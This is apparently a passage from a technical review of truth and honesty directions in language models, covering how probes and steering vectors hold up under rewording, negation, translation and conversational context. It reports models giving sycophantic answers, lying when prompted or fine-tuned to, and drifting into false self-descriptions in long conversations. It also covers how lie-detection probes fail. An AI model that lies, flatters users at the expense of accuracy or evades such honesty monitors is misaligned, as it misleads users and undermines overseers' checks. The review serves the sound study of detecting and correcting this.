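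In a smaller test, they reworded the English arguments, for example by changing "All celestial bodies are stars" to "Every single celestial body is a star". Qwen's accuracy dropped by about ten points with or without steering, so the gain from steering hardly changed (19 points with the original wording and 21 with the new wording). The gain shrank from 29 points to 23 in Mistral and to 24 in Llama. Gemma's results on the reworded arguments are identical to its averages over all ten languages in another table, which suggests a copying error.

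### Two Hindi versions of one question

Results across languages also depend on how the prompts are translated. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (Sattigeri, 2026) tested, without steering, whether models chose an accurate answer or a sycophantic one, which agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. It used 50 questions in English, in literal Hindi translation and in a culturally adapted Hindi version. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chose the sycophantic answer for none of the English questions, 2% of the literal translations and 16% of the adapted ones.

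The adaptations were mostly slight. Many only replaced an informal "I think" with a more formal and deferential "I believe", and some questions barely changed. Three other models were also more sycophantic in adapted Hindi than in English, but Sattigeri tested the literal version only on Qwen. The counts are small. Qwen gave one sycophantic answer in literal Hindi and eight in adapted Hindi, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adaptation runs from 4 to 26 points. Some questions are also flawed. One treats "India has only 28 states" as the sycophantic answer, although the supposedly better answer gives the same number.

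If the difference is real, it would change the results of steering tests. A vector that lowered the log-odds of sycophancy by 2 in both Hindi versions would cut the sycophancy rate by 13.5 percentage points on the adapted questions but only 1.7 on the literal ones.

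## Truth and honesty directions under rewording, negation and dialogue

Research on "truth directions" covers several ways an answer can be untrue, including sycophancy. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the statement is false whatever the model has learned. The answer is an error if Sydney is the best answer the model can give, but it is dishonest if the model has learned that the capital is Canberra and names Sydney because the user prefers it. One direction might separate true statements from false ones, another the model's correct answers from its errors, and another its honest answers from its lies. These directions need not be the same, and rewording the input could affect them differently.

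In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to detect true statements can fail to detect lying. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but all nearly failed on two kinds of lying. In one, the model dropped its original answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred another. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as a lie.

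The probes had an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of about 0.55 on both. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random true (or honest) example above a random false (or dishonest) one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a probe that is always backwards gives 0. On the "dishonest person" prompts, the probes tracked neither literal truth, which would have given an AUC near 0 because the labels are reversed, nor what the prompt called for, which would have given an AUC near 1.

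A probe trained on all the data together worked in every setting, so a single direction separates the classes in all of them, even though training on one setting doesn't find it.

### A probe can work where a steering vector fails

Most of the evidence on truth directions comes from probes, and a probe can still separate true from false statements after the truth direction has rotated a long way. Suppose a probe's scores for true and false statements form two bell curves with centres six standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of almost 1. If a rewording rotates the truth direction by 60 degrees and the noise is the same in all directions, the centres are three standard deviations apart along the old probe, and the AUC is still 0.98. The same rotation is a large error for steering, because the difference between the old steering vector and a correctly rotated one of equal length is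 as long as the vector itself. Like other ranking measures, AUC also doesn't detect a constant shift in all the scores.

Nor does a low cosine similarity between two probes mean that they disagree. Ying and colleagues compared the ordinary cosine with one weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

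The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the weighted cosine explained 98%. The weighted cosine's numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so it equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. It predicts transfer well because a probe whose scores follow those of a good probe will itself be good. The weighted cosine is of little use for steering because it discounts directions in which activations rarely vary, and steering along such a direction can still change the output.

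### Rewording the answer or the question

The most direct paraphrase test comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*. They gave models correct and incorrect answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. The models didn't write these answers, so the direction concerns whether an answer is true, not whether the model would have got it right.

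The paraphrase control ran five versions of every answer through Qwen2-7B and measured how much the activations varied within a subspace of a few dimensions, chosen because it separates correct from incorrect answers. The variance was 242.8 between versions of an answer and 4,223.6 between correct and incorrect answers, so style accounted for 5.4% of the total variance. A probe trained on the original answers had an AUC of 0.926 on the new versions of answers to questions it had not seen.

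However, the "paraphrases" are just the original answer and four versions that add a fixed opening, such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put,". The answer never changes, so Cho and colleagues always recorded the activation at the same last word. The 5.4% is also a share of the variance in a subspace selected for large differences in correctness, so a low figure was likely from the start.

The AUC is more informative, and it suggests that the probe is more stable than the paper implies. Cho and colleagues compare 0.926 with the probe's 0.998 on its training data and attribute the drop to features of particular paraphrases. But the questions changed too. On unseen questions with the original wording, probes on the same model scored between about 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the method, so the new openings seem to have barely lowered the AUC.

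The same direction did badly on other collections of questions. Probes trained on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. The datasets contain different questions in different formats, so the failures are weak evidence about paraphrase, but they make it risky to compute a truth vector from a single benchmark.

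In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) presented statements like "The city of Paris is in France." either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?" or "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained with different questions pointed in very similar directions. But for simple facts, a probe trained on statements alone was almost perpendicular to one trained with a question in front. Changing the final punctuation mark, where they recorded the activation, didn't explain the difference.

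So whether there was a question mattered much more than how it was worded. This is a good sign for robustness to paraphrase, and it fits the earlier evidence on question format. Asking for a judgement gives the model a task that a bare statement does not. Although the probes were nearly perpendicular, accuracy on simple facts fell sharply only at certain layers, so transfer did not always fail.

### Negation should reverse the answer

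"Paris is not in France" has the same topic as "Paris is in France" but the opposite truth value. Negation therefore tests whether a truth direction's score changes sign, not whether it stays the same. A probe that gives both sentences the same score does not account for the negation.

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but their AUC on negated statements was near 0 because they reversed the true and false labels. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both types of statement correctly.

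A small model explains the reversal. Let $t$ be 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. Let $f$ be 1 or −1 according to whether the sentence would be true without "not". In an affirmative sentence, $f = t$, and in a negated one, $f = -t$. Suppose the activation is

$$h = m + t\,d_t + f\,d_f,$$

with $d_t$ and $d_f$ perpendicular. True and false affirmative sentences then differ by $2(d_t + d_f)$, and true and false negated sentences differ by $2(d_t - d_f)$. A probe along $d_t + d_f$ separates the negated sentences in proportion to

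$$(d_t + d_f)\cdot(d_t - d_f) = \lVert d_t\rVert^2 - \lVert d_f\rVert^2,$$

so it is backwards whenever $d_f$ is longer than $d_t$.

The measurements fit this well. Poulis and colleagues estimated how much of the variation related to truth lay along each direction. At layer 7, it was about 38% for $d_f$ and 10% for $d_t$. At layer 12, it was about 33% for each, and in later layers $d_t$ accounted for more than $d_f$. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had earlier studied layer 12 and described truth as a two-dimensional structure. Poulis and colleagues argue that this structure is one stage of a transition across layers.

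The early-layer probes must have detected whether the city and the country belong together. The paper describes them as picking up surface features such as polarity, meaning whether a sentence contains "not", but that can't be quite right because none of the training sentences contained "not". In early layers, the model has apparently matched Paris with France but not yet applied the negation.

They did no steering, but their model implies that a vector computed from affirmative sentences at an early layer would mostly consist of $d_f$. Adding it to "Paris is not in Italy" would strengthen the idea that Paris is in Italy. Later layers would then apply "not" and represent the sentence as false, so a vector meant to promote "true" would have the opposite effect. Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated examples cancels $d_f$ and leaves only $d_t$, just as including both orders of the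 options cancels a preference for a letter.

Even steering with the pure vector $d_t$ doesn't commute with negation, since negating a sentence reverses its $d_t$ component ($A d_t = -d_t$). The order should matter. If steering makes the model treat "Paris is in Italy" as true, negating the sentence afterwards gives one the model treats as false, whereas negating first and then steering gives one it treats as true. Ablation can commute with negation because it removes the $d_t$ component whatever its sign.

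Whether a probe survives negation also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. These are the numbers of topics on which the probes did better than chance:

| Model | Topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
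| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, "better than chance" is a weak standard, and the choice of layer may explain part of the pattern. They tested one layer per model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, it was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched. A weaker model might pass the same test if it were tested a few layers later.

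### Extra text before or after a statement

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short scripted conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant's true or false claim. They also made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the claim, which doesn't change whether the claim is true. The two models they tested each had about 8 billion parameters.

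Probes trained on bare statements or short conversations transferred well to other conversations that ended with the claim, but very poorly to longer conversations. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens then ended every conversation with the same key phrase, a request to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations but slightly lowered accuracy among the short formats. A control phrase, a request to count letters, also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from ending every prompt with the same words.

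Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so small talk after a false claim doesn't change the model's activation at the claim. The probe failed on the long conversation because the researchers always recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, which in that version belongs to the small talk. Reading the activation at the end of the claim would avoid the problem without a key phrase, but it requires knowing where the claim is.

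The key phrase helps with monitoring but is much less suited to steering, because it gives the model a new question to answer. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens also subtracted the average activation for each topic in each format, which removes offsets. Someone checking a single conversation would have to estimate that average some other way.

Text before a statement can change the activation at the statement. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth vectors with and without a preceding passage in four models. They instructed the model to support or refute each statement, then subtracted the activation for the false response from that for the true one. The vectors with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers and grew more similar towards the middle layers, but never became identical.

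A relevant passage can be evidence for or against a statement, so some change in the vector is appropriate. The controls are more informative because random characters have no bearing on whether a statement is true. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a passage that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the vector about 22 degrees further than random characters did. But in the two smallest models, random text often turned it at least as far as a relevant passage did. These angles may overstate the problem for steering, because Adarsh and colleagues computed a vector for each statement and then averaged the angles. A steering vector is averaged over many statements, which would cancel some of the differences.

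The vectors' lengths changed much less. In the final layer, the paper's average ratios of squared lengths ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, so the lengths themselves typically changed by less than a fifth.

### When a conversation changes the answer

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, report a more dramatic effect. They gave Gemma-3-27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Then they put a scripted conversation before the questions and summed the probe's preference for the factual answer:

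$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer. Shared offsets cancel, so a negative margin means that the difference between the answers has reversed along the probe.

In a preliminary test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers, and the margin turned negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model ought to give, so they retrained it on examples with and without that instruction. They then used this more robust probe on two longer conversations. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. In both, the margin reversed for questions related to the conversation,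 such as "Do you experience qualia?", but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

The wording of the questions was identical before and after, but it is doubtful that their meaning was. The model's own answers changed along with the probe. The table shows the share of factual answers:

| Questions | No conversation | After "opposite day" | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
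| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra conversation casts the model as a believer, so the same question calls for something different than it would if put to an assistant. This makes the conversation more like the added instructions that Tan and colleagues tested than like a paraphrase. Other results are consistent with this. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth with the side the model was taking. It moved much less after an explicitly fictional story on a similar theme. Adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers reversed much of the change.

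The facts about chakras didn't change, so the probe failed as a measure of whether statements are true, though it worked as a measure of what the model would say in its current role.

The second reading fits the geometry better, because no single matrix can preserve a vector for science questions and reverse the same vector for chakra questions. The simplest explanation is that the direction stayed the same and the model moved different answers to the direction's "factual" side.

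A steering test by Lampinen and colleagues complicates this account. They computed a new direction from the token just before the answer. Adding it made the model more likely to say "yes" when no conversation came first and after the consciousness conversation, but more likely to say "no" after the chakra conversation. If the chakra conversation had only reassigned answers, adding the direction should still have favoured "yes". So the context reversed the effect of the direction itself in one of the two conversations, though this direction is not the one that the probe used.

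### Lies in other languages and other formats

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a deception probe on English and applied it to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Qwen2.5-1.5B named capital cities either honestly or after an instruction to stay in character in a story where the real capital was the wrong answer. Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral English prompts and trained the probe on these similarities. The English probe had an AUC of 1.0 in all four languages.

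The prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones, so length could have distinguished them. Nyoma therefore padded the honest prompts with meaningless filler, from an average of 42.8 tokens to 72.9, to match the length of the lie prompts in every language, and the AUC was still 1.0.

Padding the honest prompts rules out length as an explanation, but not content. Every lie prompt asks the model to play a fiction game, which even the padded honest prompts don't do, so a probe that detected this request in any language would also score 1.0. Nyoma acknowledges the shared template and tested a second format, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The average AUC across the two formats was 0.873 within a model and 0.821 when the model also changed. This is good evidence of something common to both formats, but it could be the request for a falsehood,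 which the honest prompts don't contain.

The length control also gave a poor result for Phi-3, one of the three models. When prompts were padded with filler, the AUC for a probe transferred from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The filler affected Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so Nyoma draws no conclusion about that case.

Models also make honest mistakes more often in some languages than in others, and tests of truthfulness vectors need to allow for this. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had TruthfulQA professionally translated into four languages. Across six instruction-tuned models, a judge model rated 76.5% of answers truthful in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque. From these baselines, a vector that added 0.5 to the log-odds of a truthful answer in every language would raise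 the truthful share by about 8 percentage points in English and 12 in Basque.

The benchmark also counts "I have no comment" as truthful. In a manual check, the base version of Llama-3-70B gave truthful answers to 36% of questions in English and 58% in Spanish, but 98% of its English answers were informative, compared with 67% of its Spanish ones. A steering vector could likewise raise the truthfulness score by making the model evasive.

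### What happens when researchers steer

A few of these studies also steered, with mixed results. Cho and colleagues added their correctness direction at every token while six models answered TruthfulQA questions. Going from the most negative to the most positive steering strength lowered the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points. In Qwen2-7B, it fell from 61% to 52%, while a random vector made almost no difference. They counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the benchmark's correct answers than with its incorrect ones, so a change in style may account for part of the gain. They didn't steer with the reworded answers, and they note that they haven't tested whether the effect holds on other datasets.

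Ying and colleagues changed the format by computing directions mainly from true and false statements and using them to steer Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds by only 1.05. The general direction, which classified every kind of statement well, lowered the log-odds by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help with factual questions. Opiełka and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which the vectors most stable across formats usually had weaker effects.

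In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering at low strength with a direction that perfectly separated true from false had no visible effect. The model was instructed to give certain answers, and about 20% of its responses in the test condition were truthful without steering. With steering, the share stayed between 21.4% and 22.6% as the strength rose eightfold. The largest vector added was 8.6% of the median activation length, and it was added only where the model predicts the answer. Cho and colleagues seem to have added vectors of up to a quarter of the average length at every token, so the two results may not conflict.

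Nyoma tried to turn honest answers into lies by adding a deception direction, and lies into honest answers by subtracting it. Adding it removed the correct word on all eight test facts, which met a loose criterion for success. But the outputs were nonsense, such as "Snowfall" for Everest, and none met the strict criterion of a plausible false answer. Subtracting the direction never restored the truth. Nyoma concludes that the direction is readable but not writable, though with only eight facts, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 31%. In a separate test on a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned to lie, steering towards honesty raised the average number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10 out of 20.
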